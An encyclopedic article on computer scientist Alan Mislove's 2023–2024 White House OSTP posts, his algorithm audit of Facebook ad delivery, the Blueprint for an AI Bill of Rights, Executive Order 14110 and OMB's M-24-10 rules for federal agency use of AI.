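# Alan Mislove at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy and the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights

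## Who Alan Mislove is and which White House posts he held

Alan Mislove is a professor of computer science at Northeastern University in Boston who studies how large online systems treat their users. From January 2023 to August 2024 he worked in the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which advises the president. He joined as Assistant Director for Data and Democracy and left as Deputy U.S. Chief Technology Officer for Privacy.

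In October 2022, while Mislove was still at Northeastern, OSTP published the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a non-binding document that sets out five principles for automated systems. He inherited the Blueprint, and during his time in government the Biden administration was writing binding rules on some of the same subjects.

Mislove did measurement research before he moved into policy. According to his CV from before his White House years, he finished a doctorate on online social networks at Rice University in 2009 and started at Northeastern that September. His early papers measured things like the growth of the photo site Flickr and the blocking of BitTorrent traffic. From 2013, he and his co-authors used similar methods to study commercial algorithms, starting with how Google personalizes search results and whether retail sites show different shoppers different prices. They later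 studied Uber's surge pricing and bias on freelance marketplaces.

Researchers call this kind of study an algorithm audit. The auditor, often an outsider, tests a system already in use to learn how it treats different people. Auditors usually cannot see the company's code, so they change one input at a time and measure the outputs. This can raise legal problems. Mislove's Northeastern University faculty biography, *Alan Mislove*, lists him as a plaintiff in an American Civil Liberties Union lawsuit over the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal anti-hacking law. The university describes the suit as a successful constitutional challenge on behalf of online discrimination research.

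### An audit step by step: Facebook's ad delivery

In March 2019 the U.S. Department of Housing and Urban Development sued Facebook, alleging that its advertising platform enabled housing discrimination. Until then, most of the public argument had been about targeting, an advertiser's choices about who may see an ad. Facebook replied that the department had "no evidence" that its delivery system, which picks the people who actually see the ad, played a part. *Discrimination through optimization* (Ali, Korolova and colleagues, 2019), which Mislove wrote with five others, provided such evidence.

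Facebook uses an auction to choose which ad fills each slot on a person's screen. The highest bid does not always win, because Facebook ranks the eligible ads by a "total value" that combines the bid with its estimates of how well the ad performs in general and how much this person will care about it. This can skew an ad's audience in two ways, even when the advertiser left it open to everyone. Some groups may cost more to reach, so an ad with a low bid loses the auctions for them. Facebook may also predict that an ad suits one group better and show it to that group more often.

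The team tested both as ordinary paying customers, spending a little over $8,500. To get comparable audiences, they uploaded 20 lists of a million randomly generated North American phone numbers each, and Facebook matched about 220,000 users per list. Separate lists let the team run several copies of an ad without the copies bidding against each other. They ran the ads in each experiment at the same time, because different people are online at different hours, and collected Facebook's delivery statistics every two minutes.

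Those statistics include gender and location but not race, so the team had to build its own measure. North Carolina's public voter records list each voter's race, and Facebook reports delivery by media market, a group of counties that share television and radio stations. The team picked voters so that, within one audience, the market gave away the race:

| Media markets | Audience A | Audience B |
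|---|---|---|
| Wilmington; Raleigh–Durham | 400,000 white voters | 400,000 Black voters |
| Charlotte; Greensboro; Greenville–Spartanburg; Greenville–New Bern | 400,000 Black voters | 400,000 white voters |

An ad that reached someone in Raleigh had almost certainly reached a white voter on the list if it was aimed at audience A, or a Black voter if it was aimed at audience B. A third audience followed the same pattern as A but was larger, with roughly 900,000 voters of each race. About a tenth of deliveries went outside these markets, where the team could not infer race.

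The team first tested the effect of budget by running one ad at daily limits from $1 to $50 and changing nothing else. The share of men in the audience fell as spending rose, from over 55% at the lowest budgets to under 45% at the highest. When the ads were open to all U.S. users, the correlation between budget and the share of men was −0.88. This fits the idea that women cost more to reach, so an advertiser with a small budget reaches more men without targeting them.

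Then they fixed the budget and varied the content. With identical targeting, a bodybuilding ad reached an audience that was more than 75% male, and a cosmetics ad reached one that was more than 90% female. The team stripped the ads down to a bare link, added the parts back one by one, and found that the image caused nearly all of the difference. In another run, they swapped the two images after six and a half hours. Within an hour the gender split had flipped, though men and women were clicking at about the same rates as before.

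That last result suggested that Facebook's software was classifying the picture before anyone clicked. To test this, the team made five stereotypically masculine and five stereotypically feminine images 98% transparent, so that people saw a white square but a computer could still recover the picture from the file. When shown to all U.S. users, the invisible masculine images reached an audience about 60% male and the invisible feminine ones about 45% male, much the same as the visible versions. Viewers could not have told the ads apart, so the difference had to come from automated classification, though how the classifier worked remained unknown.

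The team also had to decide which gaps were too large to be chance. For two ads that reached n₁ and n₂ people, of whom shares p₁ and p₂ were men (or white), and with p as the share in both audiences combined, they computed:

Z = (p₁ − p₂) / √( p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) )

They required a Z of at least 2.576, which corresponds to 99% confidence. For example, if one ad's audience were 45% men and another's were 40%, the difference would fall short of that threshold if each ad reached 1,000 people (Z is about 2.3) but meet it if each reached 2,000 (about 3.2).

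Job and housing ads have legal implications that bodybuilding ads do not. The team wrote ads for eleven occupations, each with five versions of the image, and ran them all for 24 hours, targeted at the same large North Carolina audience. The lumberjack ads reached an audience over 90% male and over 70% white, while the janitor ads reached one over 65% female and over 75% Black. In the most skewed cases, supermarket cashier ads reached an audience that was 85% female, and taxi driver ads reached one that was 75% Black. Competition from other advertisers cannot explain the gaps, because the ads ran at the same time with the same budget and the same eligible audience. Comparing the eleven jobs in pairs required 55 tests, so the team used a stricter threshold for statistical significance, and most of the differences still met it.

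For housing, the team varied whether the ad offered a home for rent or for sale and whether it looked cheap or luxurious. The Black share of the audience ranged from 51% to over 72%. These racial figures are more reliable than the ones for jobs because the team ran every housing ad on both audience A and audience B, so any regional preference, such as one for luxury rentals, would cancel out. The job ads went only to the larger audience, in which region and race always coincide, so some of their racial gap could be regional.

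Ali and colleagues called the effect they found "skew". They said that skew in cosmetics ads might reinforce gender stereotypes but is unlikely to raise legal problems, while skew in job and housing ads is potentially discriminatory in the legal sense. Their findings about lumberjack ads applied only to the ones they ran. Their point for regulators concerned a recent lawsuit settlement, in which Facebook agreed to stop advertisers from targeting housing, job and credit ads by age, gender or ZIP code. The settlement doesn't change how Facebook chooses who in the audience sees an ad, and may even give that choice more influence, since an advertiser who can't narrow the audience leaves Facebook a larger one to choose from.

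According to the university, Mislove's research figured in the Justice Department's first Fair Housing Act charge against an algorithm. Ali and colleagues built on, among other studies, a 2018 analysis of legal liability for discriminatory job ads co-written by Deirdre Mulligan. By the summer of 2023, Mulligan was running the technology team at OSTP, where Mislove also worked.

### What OSTP can and cannot do

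Congress created OSTP in 1976, inside the Executive Office of the President, to give presidents a permanent source of scientific advice. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy* (2023), the office also coordinates science and technology policy across agencies, carries information between them and the White House, and helps settle disputes when their responsibilities overlap. OSTP does much of this through the National Science and Technology Council, a cabinet-level body it manages. Mulligan (2024) likewise said in a July speech that OSTP advises the president and senior staff and coordinates federal technology policy.

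OSTP has no general power to give agencies orders. Congress sometimes assigns it a specific task, such as standardizing the conflict-of-interest disclosures that federally funded researchers make. Otherwise, binding instructions have to come from someone else, such as the president through an executive order or the White House budget office through a memorandum. OSTP staff can shape those documents, but their names rarely appear on them, so it is hard to credit any one official with a result.

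The office is also small and relies heavily on people on loan. Its budget covered 26 full-time positions in fiscal year 2022, but a staff list from that October has 136 names. Most of the rest were fellows, civil servants on loan from other agencies and outside experts, including academics, whom universities can lend under a federal exchange program. Mislove appears to have been on such a loan, since his post was temporary and his university job was kept open, but the mechanism is not named in the announcement of his appointment.

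Under President Biden, OSTP had six policy teams. The technology team was formally the office of the U.S. Chief Technology Officer (CTO). Biden never filled the CTO position, which requires Senate confirmation, so a principal deputy ran the team. The principal deputy when Mislove arrived was Alexander Macgillivray. In *Remarks of Alexander Macgillivray at the State of the Net Conference*, Macgillivray (2023) said his team was doing a lot of work on privacy, AI and broadband access. Mulligan had taken over by August. The White House said the team's job was to bring technical expertise into federal policy, improve public services with data, and manage the risks of AI while using its benefits.

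### His titles and their dates

Stening (2023), in *Northeastern professor headed to White House's Office of Science Technology Policy*, reported on 19 January 2023 that Mislove had been appointed Assistant Director for Data and Democracy for one year. The post dealt with automated systems, data and privacy. Mislove paused his teaching and research but stayed on Northeastern's faculty. Asked about the Blueprint, he spoke of it as a finished document that "sets a number of guidelines and ideal properties" for automated systems.

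Any account that puts Mislove at OSTP in 2022 is therefore wrong. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist from Haverford College who studies fairness in machine learning, held the title then. She appeared as Assistant Director for Data and Democracy at the Brookings Institution's event *Unpacking the White House Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* on 5 December 2022, where she presented the Blueprint on OSTP's behalf. Her host introduced her as the official who led OSTP's work on AI and society, including the Blueprint. News of Mislove's appointment to the same post came about six weeks later.

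The White House's *OSTP Staff as of October 2, 2023* (2023) still lists him as Assistant Director for Data and Democracy. It gives titles but not teams, so his post may have belonged to the technology team or to another one, such as Science and Society. It also lists several deputy CTOs, including Austin Bonner for policy and Denice Ross for "tech capacity", but none for privacy. When Axios (2023) reported Bonner's promotion that August, Mulligan's note to staff had included privacy among the subjects Bonner would work on. A separate deputy for privacy seems to have come later.

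The program of a May 2024 IEEE workshop describes Mislove as "currently serving" as Deputy U.S. Chief Technology Officer for Privacy, so his title changed between October 2023 and May 2024. No official notice of the change has turned up, nor has a 2024 OSTP staff list that would narrow the range.

The same gap leaves open whether Mislove was briefly "acting" deputy at the start, but there is no evidence that he was. The workshop program, the university and Mislove himself all give the title without "acting", and no known source includes the word, so the plain title is the right one to use.

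Mislove writes on his website that he was deputy CTO for privacy "during most of 2023 and 2024", working on AI, privacy and government use of technology. The October 2023 staff list rules that out for most of 2023, so he most likely combined two posts under the more senior title. Northeastern says more precisely that he was at OSTP from January 2023 to August 2024, "most recently" as deputy CTO. His one-year appointment had lasted about nineteen months. Mislove also lists an undated stint as Senior Privacy Expert at the Federal Trade Commission, the main federal consumer protection agency.

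## What the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights says and who wrote it

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) published the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* in 2022, three months before Mislove joined the office. The document is 73 pages long, and its five principles take up three of them. Most of the rest is a "technical companion" for people who build or use automated systems. For each principle, it gives examples of systems that went wrong, lists expectations, and describes laws or practices that already meet some of them. Friedler, who held Mislove's first post before him, told the Brookings Institution audience in December 2022 that the expectations form "a sort of checklist for action".

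### Which systems it covers

The Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights applies to automated systems that could "meaningfully impact" people's rights, opportunities, or access to critical resources or services.

The first part excludes very little. OSTP defined an automated system as any system, software or process that uses computation to determine outcomes, make or aid decisions, inform policy, collect data, or otherwise interact with people. It excluded only "passive computing infrastructure", such as web hosting and data storage. Nearly all the limits therefore come from the second part, which covers rights such as privacy, voting and free speech; opportunities such as education, housing, credit and jobs; and critical services such as healthcare and government benefits. The appendix lists examples as different as tenant screening, plagiarism detectors, ankle monitors and electrical grid controls.

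The test does not depend on whether a system counts as AI. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a Brown University computer scientist who worked on the Blueprint at OSTP, explained in Hendrix's interview *Unpacking the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022) that what people called AI in October 2022 "could change by November, 2022". ChatGPT was released that November. He also thought the technology mattered less than the harm. In Brown University's *Brown computer scientist aims to protect people* (2022), he said that a spreadsheet whose score keeps someone in jail before trial is as bad as a sophisticated AI system that does the same.

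The Blueprint's scope is arguably too wide. Read literally, it means that a landlord who ranks applicants in a spreadsheet should consult the affected community, test for racial disparities and publish an impact assessment. OSTP answered that safeguards should be proportionate to the possible harm, and that particular sectors would probably need their own guidance. Alex Engler, a fellow at Brookings, partly supported this at the December event. He said the European Union was trying to write binding rules for many uses of algorithms in a single law, and called that "an incredibly hard, nearly unsolvable problem". American agencies could instead fit rules to the fields they knew. On that view, the wide scope does little harm in a voluntary document, but Congress couldn't have enacted the Blueprint as written.

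### The five principles

Under the principle of safe and effective systems, developers should consult the people a system will affect, ideally before they build it, and then test it in conditions close to real use. The tests should cover both the software and the staff who will work with it. OSTP expected an algorithm to do at least as well as the human procedure it replaces, both before launch and for as long as it runs. Canceling the launch should be a real option. Axios, in *White House's AI "Bill of Rights" enters crowded field* (2022), highlighted a model meant to predict sepsis in hospital patients. Hundreds of hospitals used it, but an independent study found that it performed worse than its designer had claimed and wore out staff with false alarms.

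Developers should also be able to justify each kind of data they use, and a historical link to the outcome isn't enough. Data that comes from another algorithm needs extra care because it can create feedback loops. In one of OSTP's examples, a policing algorithm kept sending officers to neighborhoods they already visited regularly, even when crime was higher elsewhere, because it relied on earlier arrests and its own earlier predictions.

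OSTP defined algorithmic discrimination as unjustified different treatment or impacts that disfavor people because of their race, sex, disability or another legally protected characteristic. This definition is broader than illegal discrimination. Under the Blueprint, developers should test for disparities between groups before and after launch, and check their data for proxies, attributes that correlate closely enough with a trait such as race to stand in for it. If they find a disparity, they should compare several models and choose the one with the least adverse impact. A deployer that keeps using a system despite a disparity should document why.

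One of the cases involved a widely used healthcare algorithm that recommended patients for early help. It predicted their future needs from the cost of their past care. Black patients generally had less access to care, so their care had cost less than that of equally ill white patients, and the algorithm underestimated their needs. The researchers who documented this showed that predicting a more direct measure of health, such as active chronic conditions, reduced the bias.

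On data privacy, OSTP considered the terms of service that people click through on most websites inadequate. It said developers should collect only what a specific purpose strictly requires and set a date for deleting it. Consent should cover a particular use, by a particular organization, for a limited time. If someone withdraws consent, the company should delete the data and remove it from any model trained on it, which can mean retraining the model. OSTP opposed continuous surveillance in workplaces, public schools and public accommodations, and wanted extra protection for data about health, employment, education, criminal justice and personal finance. Its examples include breathing machines for sleep apnea that sent usage data to patients' insurers, which could then refuse to cover the machine. The patients didn't know anyone but their doctor was monitoring them.

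Individual consent can't solve all of this. At Brookings, Friedler pointed out that a social network can use what its members share to learn about friends who never joined. She said this was part of the reason OSTP wrote about harm to communities as well as to individuals.

Under the principle of notice and explanation, people should know when an automated system is in use and how it contributed to a decision about them. The deployer should publish a plain-language description of the system, name who is responsible for it, and explain the decision when it is made or soon afterwards. The explanation has to reflect the factors that actually led to the result. For high-stakes settings such as criminal justice, OSTP went much further and said developers should use "only fully transparent models", whose behavior they can explain in advance. A strict reading would rule out most neural networks,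 including today's language models.

In one case, an older client with disabilities lost Medicaid-funded home care. The client's lawyer couldn't find out why until a witness at a court hearing said the state had recently adopted a new algorithm to determine eligibility.

Finally, people should be able to opt out of an automated system in favor of a human alternative "where appropriate", and to reach a person who can fix mistakes. When that person overrules the system, the correction should reach every part of it and undo any consequences of the original decision. In high-risk matters such as sentencing and medical care, a human should consider the case before the system can affect it. OSTP cited a patient who couldn't get pain medication because hospital software had confused her medication history with her dog's. Even after she found the explanation, her doctors were afraid to override the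 system.

At the Brookings event, Jerome Greco, a supervising attorney at the Legal Aid Society in New York, described a similar fear among judges, who take the blame if they ignore an algorithm's sentencing advice and things go badly, but can point to the advice if they followed it. Greco thought that human review would work only if reviewers could override the system without suffering for it. The Blueprint calls for training and oversight to counter "automation bias", people's tendency to defer to a computer, but not for protecting reviewers who override the system.

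### Independent evaluation and public reporting

The Blueprint's recommendations on independent evaluation are the closest to Mislove's field. The Blueprint asks developers to design systems that outsiders can test, for example through an interface that lets a researcher's software query the system directly. It says researchers, journalists, inspectors general and third-party auditors should get timely access to the version that is ready for release, along with samples of the data. It also says the company shouldn't filter what they see, and shouldn't be able to revoke their access without a "reasonable and verified justification".

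Ali and colleagues studied Facebook as paying customers, without the access that OSTP described. With it, they could have tested the delivery system more directly. Facebook should also have tested for racial disparities itself and published the results.

This kind of access depends on the company's cooperation, though. The passages on evaluation contain no protections for researchers who test a system without permission, the concern behind the lawsuit Mislove joined. While OSTP was gathering views, one of its public panels discussed the need to protect third-party audits. Christo Wilson, a computer scientist at Northeastern like Mislove, was on that panel, but OSTP's summary doesn't attribute the point to anyone.

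OSTP also wanted companies and agencies to report on their own systems. A safety report should describe the training data, what the public said during consultation, error rates for each demographic group, and the results of any independent evaluation. For discrimination, OSTP asked for an "algorithmic impact assessment", which includes any remaining disparities and what the organization did about them. Reports on human fallback should give average and maximum waiting times. OSTP wanted all of this in plain language and in a machine-readable form, which would help researchers compare many systems.

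The reporting provisions have two significant limits. Reports should be public "whenever possible", but if intellectual property, law enforcement or national security concerns prevent release, they should go to an oversight body. OSTP also asked for independent evaluation only under the principles on safety, discrimination and privacy. For notice and human fallback, it relied on organizations to report on themselves.

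Mislove's name appears in none of the 115 endnotes, but his research is almost certainly in the Blueprint. OSTP's examples of discrimination include ad delivery systems that direct supermarket cashier ads overwhelmingly to women and taxi company jobs mainly to Black people. Those match the most skewed results in the Facebook study. The endnote cites a 2019 *Harvard Business Review* article, *All the Ways Hiring Algorithms Can Introduce Bias*, by Miranda Bogen, one of Mislove's co-authors on the Facebook study, so the finding seems to have reached the White House through her article.

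### Who wrote it

OSTP put no authors' names on the Blueprint. The closest thing to a list of credits is an appendix that names officials who opened its public panels. They include Alondra Nelson, Deputy Director for Science and Society; Venkatasubramanian, Assistant Director for Science and Justice; Friedler, Assistant Director for Data and Democracy; and Rashida Richardson, Senior Policy Advisor for Data and Democracy. Opening a panel doesn't mean an official helped draft the text, so other evidence is needed to establish who did what.

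Nelson set out the plan in an October 2021 op-ed and presented the Blueprint a year later. In *Remarks of Dr. Alondra Nelson at the White House Gathering*, Nelson (2022) spoke of parents who went to jail after facial recognition misidentified them, and of patients whom a biased algorithm had blocked from receiving an organ transplant. Venkatasubramanian's part in the Blueprint is the best documented. He was at OSTP from May 2021 to August 2022, and Hendrix introduced him as someone who "had a hand in writing it". He said that "a whole team of us" had worked on it. The main evidence for Friedler's part is her Brookings host's statement that she led the work.

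The public part of the process took a year. OSTP held six panels with outside groups and asked for comments on biometric technologies, such as facial recognition, which identify or analyze people from their bodies or behavior. It received 130 responses, and two listening sessions drew more than 300 people. Staff also met with companies including Google, Meta and Microsoft, civil rights groups, and high school activists. Mislove isn't in any of the lists of participants.

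Other agencies also had a say in the text, and Venkatasubramanian told Hendrix that it took time to make sure everyone in the government was comfortable with it. Some colleagues initially asked why the team was being so negative about technology. He answered that safety belts don't make cars worse and even let people drive faster.

### Legal status and criticism

OSTP wrote on the Blueprint's second page that the document "is non-binding and does not constitute U.S. government policy". Compliance is voluntary, and nobody can sue the government for ignoring it. Mislove accurately described the Blueprint to Northeastern's news site in January 2023 as setting "guidelines and ideal properties" for automated systems.

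Greco, a defense lawyer, explained at Brookings that police run a photo through facial recognition and put the match in a photo lineup, where a witness picks that person out. Prosecutors then use the witness at trial without introducing the match as evidence, so Greco gets no hearing at which to challenge it. The Blueprint is a white paper and can't give him the hearing that a statute could.

Its defenders mostly accepted this but argued that the document was still useful. Friedler said that OSTP wasn't "breaking new ground" with the principles, but was putting the weight of the White House behind them and helping to put them into practice. Engler told Hendrix that people were tired of AI ethics statements, but that it was "fundamentally different when the White House does it". The White House's announcement, also titled *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022), suggested that workers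 use the document to argue for better conditions and that parents use it to question school administrators.

On the same day, the White House published *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key Actions to Advance Tech Accountability* (2022), which included some commitments by agencies. Harlan Yu, the director of Upturn, a nonprofit that works on technology and civil rights, mentioned two of them at Brookings. The housing department would issue guidance on tenant screening, and the education department would make recommendations about AI in classrooms.

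The effect of such promises depended on the agencies. Engler said that policy is probably better when an agency wants to act, but "if the agency doesn't want to do it, you get nothing". He had seen very little on insurance and almost nothing on law enforcement. The Trump administration had earlier ordered agencies to report on their authority to regulate AI, and by Engler's account basically all of them except the health department ignored the order.

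Some agencies also lacked the necessary powers. Engler told Hendrix that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission could act against an employer that uses a discriminatory hiring tool, but not against the company that sells it. Venkatasubramanian replied that the government could also act through a Labor Department office, which can set hiring guidelines for companies with federal contracts.

An audience member at Brookings made a more hopeful comparison, to the 1973 federal advisory committee report *Records, Computers, and the Rights of Citizens*. Congress passed the Privacy Act the year after that report, and OSTP had linked its own principles to it. Congress didn't pass a similar law after the Blueprint, although White House rules later required federal agencies to provide notice and appeal for some uses of AI.

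The most heated criticism concerned the police and intelligence agencies. OSTP wrote that the principles do not limit the lawful activities of government agencies, particularly police, national security and intelligence work. It added that police might need to withhold notice to protect their sources and methods. Yu was "extremely troubled" by this, because people most need protection in those areas. Greco called it the most disappointing part and noted that several amendments in the original Bill of Rights exist to control that kind of power. The Nexus of Privacy collected similar reactions in *White House Releases a "Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights"*, including one from ReNika Moore of the American Civil Liberties Union, who wanted "no loopholes or carve-outs".

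In the disclaimer itself, OSTP argued that these agencies remain subject to courts, privacy law and their own AI policies. Yu also thought politics had made the disclaimer necessary. Policing is within the Blueprint's scope, since the appendix lists predictive policing, license plate readers and real-time facial recognition among the systems it should cover. But the Blueprint is nonbinding, so it couldn't have limited lawful police work even without the disclaimer. The remaining concern is what the disclaimer signals to agencies. Greco worried that an explicit exemption would embolden those that already expected to escape scrutiny, and Friedler didn't respond to that point at the event.

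There was also a second voluntary federal document to reconcile with the Blueprint, the AI Risk Management Framework, which Congress had told the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, to develop. It came out in January 2023. NIST wrote for organizations that want to manage the risks of AI, while OSTP started from what the public should be entitled to and covered software that few people would call AI. In the Blueprint, OSTP described NIST's planned framework as covering accuracy, explainability, privacy, safety and bias, among other things. These topics overlap heavily with the Blueprint's principles, but the description includes no equivalent of opting out or reaching a person.

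An organization could follow both the Blueprint and NIST's framework, and OSTP presented NIST's work as an example of the Blueprint's principles being put into practice. *Operationalizing the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2024) discusses the two together as "pivotal frameworks". But OSTP did not say which an organization should choose if it had time for only one, and only NIST's framework had a mandate from Congress.

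## The AI executive order and the rules for government use of AI, 2023 to 2024

According to *Why is the government considering new rules on AI safety?*, a 2026 article in Northeastern Global News, the university's news site, Mislove "helped draft" Executive Order 14110, President Biden's AI order of 30 October 2023. The article gives his title at the time as Deputy U.S. Chief Technology Officer for Privacy. He was still Assistant Director for Data and Democracy four weeks before Biden signed the order, so he probably did most of the work under that earlier title. The university did not specify which parts he worked on.

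Mislove has given more detail about the subject, but not about the document. In *Los algoritmos tienen el poder de influir en la gente*, a November 2024 interview for the Spanish newspaper El País, he told Pérez Colomé that one of the key things "we" worked on was defining the practices the government must follow when it uses AI. He said a main point was telling people when an algorithm makes a decision that could hurt them, and letting them appeal.

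That description closely matches two duties in a March 2024 memorandum from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB). Biden's order required OMB to write the memorandum in coordination with OSTP's director, so Mislove's office had an official way to shape it. But "we" could mean a few colleagues or the whole administration, and neither document lists its drafters. It's reasonable to conclude that he contributed to the rules for government use, but not that he was responsible for any particular provision.

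According to the interview's introduction, he also helped create new legislation, and NULab, a research center at Northeastern, repeated this claim in English. Congress passed no such law. The order and the memorandum were executive policy, which a later president can withdraw, and President Trump withdrew the order in January 2025.

### What Biden told agencies to do

Executive Order 14110, the White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), takes up 36 pages of the Federal Register, the government's official journal. Most of it assigns tasks to agencies and sets deadlines for them.

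The most important assignment for the Blueprint went to OMB. Biden wanted it to set binding minimum practices for any government use of AI that affects people's rights or safety, including practices "derived from" NIST's risk framework and the Blueprint, which OSTP had published a year earlier as a non-binding document. He named six of these practices: consulting the public, checking data quality, reducing discrimination, giving notice, monitoring systems in use, and offering human review of adverse decisions.

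The civil rights sections came closest to Mislove's research. Biden gave the housing department 180 days to issue guidance on how fair housing and credit laws apply to online ads, including on platforms that "use algorithms to facilitate advertising delivery". Such algorithms were the subject of the 2019 Facebook study, but no known source credits Mislove with that clause. Biden also gave the Labor Department a year to write guidance for federal contractors on AI in hiring, the approach Venkatasubramanian had suggested in 2022.

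Public benefits were harder to regulate because states run many of the programs and OMB's rules cover only federal agencies. Biden told the health department to publish a plan for state and local use of automated systems in the benefits it oversees. The plan had to promote notice, checks for unjust denials, and appeals to human reviewers. These safeguards might have helped the client described in the Blueprint who lost Medicaid home care because of an unexplained algorithm, though a plan to promote them is weaker than a rule requiring them. The Agriculture Department had to write similar guidance for its own programs, including how to audit the logic behind individual decisions.

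The order gave the Attorney General a year to report on the use of AI in sentencing, bail, surveillance and crime forecasting, in consultation with OSTP's director and others. The report was to recommend best practices and limits on use, but the order itself set no limits on local police.

Mislove's colleagues presented the order as a response to harms they had already described. In her February 2024 speech, *Remarks of Deirdre Mulligan at the State of the Net Conference* (2024), Mulligan recalled Macgillivray's talk a year earlier about algorithms that denied Black Americans lifesaving care. She pointed out that the health department was now required to write a strategic plan for AI. Biden had also told the department to set up a safety program to track clinical errors caused by AI.

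On privacy, Biden mostly ordered the government to review its own practices. OMB had to identify the personal information that agencies buy, including from data brokers, and evaluate how they handle it, except when they use it for national security. It also had to ask the public how to improve privacy impact assessments, in which agencies assess the privacy risks of their systems. These measures did not restrict what data brokers could collect or sell to anyone else.

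Other privacy tasks concerned technologies that let people analyze data while limiting what they learn about individuals. One example is differential privacy, in which an analyst adds random noise to a statistic before publishing it. Adding or removing one person's record can then change the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε, so a smaller ε means stronger privacy and usually a less accurate statistic. Agencies had no standard way to judge such guarantees, and the order gave NIST a year to write guidelines for judging them.

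### Reporting by AI developers and the Defense Production Act

Biden also gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports from companies developing "dual-use foundation models". These are large, broadly trained models that could pose a serious security risk, for example by making it much easier for a non-expert to build a biological weapon. Companies had to report on their training plans, security measures, who held the trained model, and the results of tests in which people tried to make it misbehave.

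Until Commerce set its own threshold, the reporting duty applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Owners of computing clusters with a theoretical capacity of at least 10²⁰ operations per second had to report those too. A cluster of that size running at full capacity would take about eleven and a half days to reach the 10²⁶ threshold.

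Biden relied on the Defense Production Act for legal authority. Congress passed the act in 1950, during the Korean War, to secure supplies for national defense. The House held hearings on the administration's AI policy in December 2023 and March 2024, and critics objected that the president was stretching an old defense law to regulate a commercial technology without asking Congress.

The administration answered in the order itself, where Biden wrote that the reports would "ensure and verify the continuous availability of safe, reliable, and effective AI", including for national defense and critical infrastructure. This is a reasonable argument for requiring reports on models that could help someone make a weapon, especially since companies didn't need permission to train or release anything. The argument is weaker for the interim threshold, which depended on computing power and not on what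 a model could do, so a company with no defense business could have to report on an ordinary commercial product.

The rules for government use had a stronger legal basis. A president can direct how agencies use software, and OMB could also cite two laws on federal AI use that Congress passed in 2020 and 2022. No evidence links Mislove to the reporting duties.

### How OMB's memorandum worked

OMB published a draft two days after Biden signed the order and received just over 200 written comments, according to its *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024). OMB's director, Shalanda Young, issued the final version on 28 March 2024, the last day the order allowed. In *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), usually called M-24-10, Young gave each agency 60 days to name a Chief AI Officer,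 who would make many of the decisions that followed.

An agency first had to decide whether its software counted as AI. OMB excluded systems that only follow rules written by people, but said no system was too simple to count. The rules therefore covered a scoring formula whose weights came from past data, even if it fit in a spreadsheet, but not a formula that staff wrote by hand. The Blueprint was broader and covered both kinds of formula. OMB also left out national security systems and exempted the intelligence agencies from the risk rules.

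The agency then had to classify the use. AI is rights-impacting if its output is a "principal basis" for a decision about a particular person or organization that significantly affects their civil rights, equal opportunities, or access to critical government services. It is safety-impacting if its output produces an action, or is a principal basis for a decision, that could significantly affect human life or well-being, the environment, critical infrastructure, or strategic assets. A use can be both, and OMB included medical diagnosis in its lists of uses presumed to be rights-impacting and safety-impacting.

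The rights list also included tenant screening, hiring, asylum decisions and, in law enforcement, facial recognition, crime forecasting and license plate readers. This partly addressed the objection of Yu and Greco, who had criticized the Blueprint's disclaimer about police. Federal police now had binding rules, although state and local police still did not.

The lists left agencies some discretion. OMB presumed that a listed use was covered if the AI would "significantly influence" the outcome, but a Chief AI Officer could overturn the presumption by finding that the output wasn't a principal basis for the decision. An agency might argue that its caseworkers make every decision and the software only advises them, but that distinction means little if they are as reluctant to overrule the software as Greco's judges were. When an officer overturned the presumption, OMB required a written risk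 assessment, a report within 30 days and, in most cases, a public summary.

Once a use was covered, the minimum practices applied. They turned much of the Blueprint into duties for federal agencies, but not all of it:

| Blueprint principle | What M-24-10 required | What it left out |
|---|---|---|
| Safe and effective systems | An impact assessment, realistic testing, internal review and monitoring | Access for outside researchers and journalists |
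| Protection from discrimination | Checks for proxies and for gaps between groups | Comparing several models to find the least harmful |
| Data privacy | A record of where the data came from and whether it suits the task | New rules on consent and deletion |
| Notice and explanation | A plain-language public entry and notice of adverse decisions | A new duty to explain each decision |
| Human alternatives | Human review on appeal and an opt-out, where practicable | An opt-out from fraud detection and criminal investigation |

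The requirements in the first and third rows, and the public entry, also applied to safety-impacting AI. The discrimination checks, individual notices, appeals and opt-outs applied only to rights-impacting AI. Privacy, which was in Mislove's later job title, changed least. OMB excluded risks to the privacy of the data that goes into a system from its definition of AI risk, and left those risks to existing policies.

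One of the testing rules resembled Mislove's algorithm audits. If an agency couldn't get a vendor's code, model or data, it had to test the system some other way, such as by sending it queries and observing the outputs. But OMB's "independent" evaluator could be another office in the same agency, as long as that office hadn't been directly involved in developing the system. The rule that came closest to giving outsiders access required agencies to publish their custom-built code and models, with exceptions for security, privacy and contracts.

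Agencies had until 1 December 2024 to comply or stop using the AI. An agency could ask OMB before 15 October for one extension of up to a year. Mislove left OSTP in August.

Waivers were more flexible. A Chief AI Officer could waive a requirement for a particular system if meeting it would increase overall risks to rights or safety, or would create an "unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". Waivers had no fixed end date, but the agency had to certify each year that they were still valid. The officer had a conflict of interest, because they were also responsible for promoting AI within the agency.

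### Following a benefits claim through the rules

A federal agency might buy machine-learning software that flags benefits claims as probably fraudulent, with each flag stopping payment. The software would be presumed to affect people's rights, because OMB's list of such uses includes detecting fraud against government services. The Chief AI Officer would have trouble arguing that the flag isn't a principal basis for the decision, since it stops payment by itself.

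Before using the software, the agency has to assess it, including the difficult question of what it has learned to predict. If the vendor trained it on past investigations, it may have learned to predict whom investigators suspect rather than who commits fraud. OMB told agencies to use a target that they can measure reliably and that represents the real outcome. The target used by the healthcare algorithm described in the Blueprint did not meet this standard.

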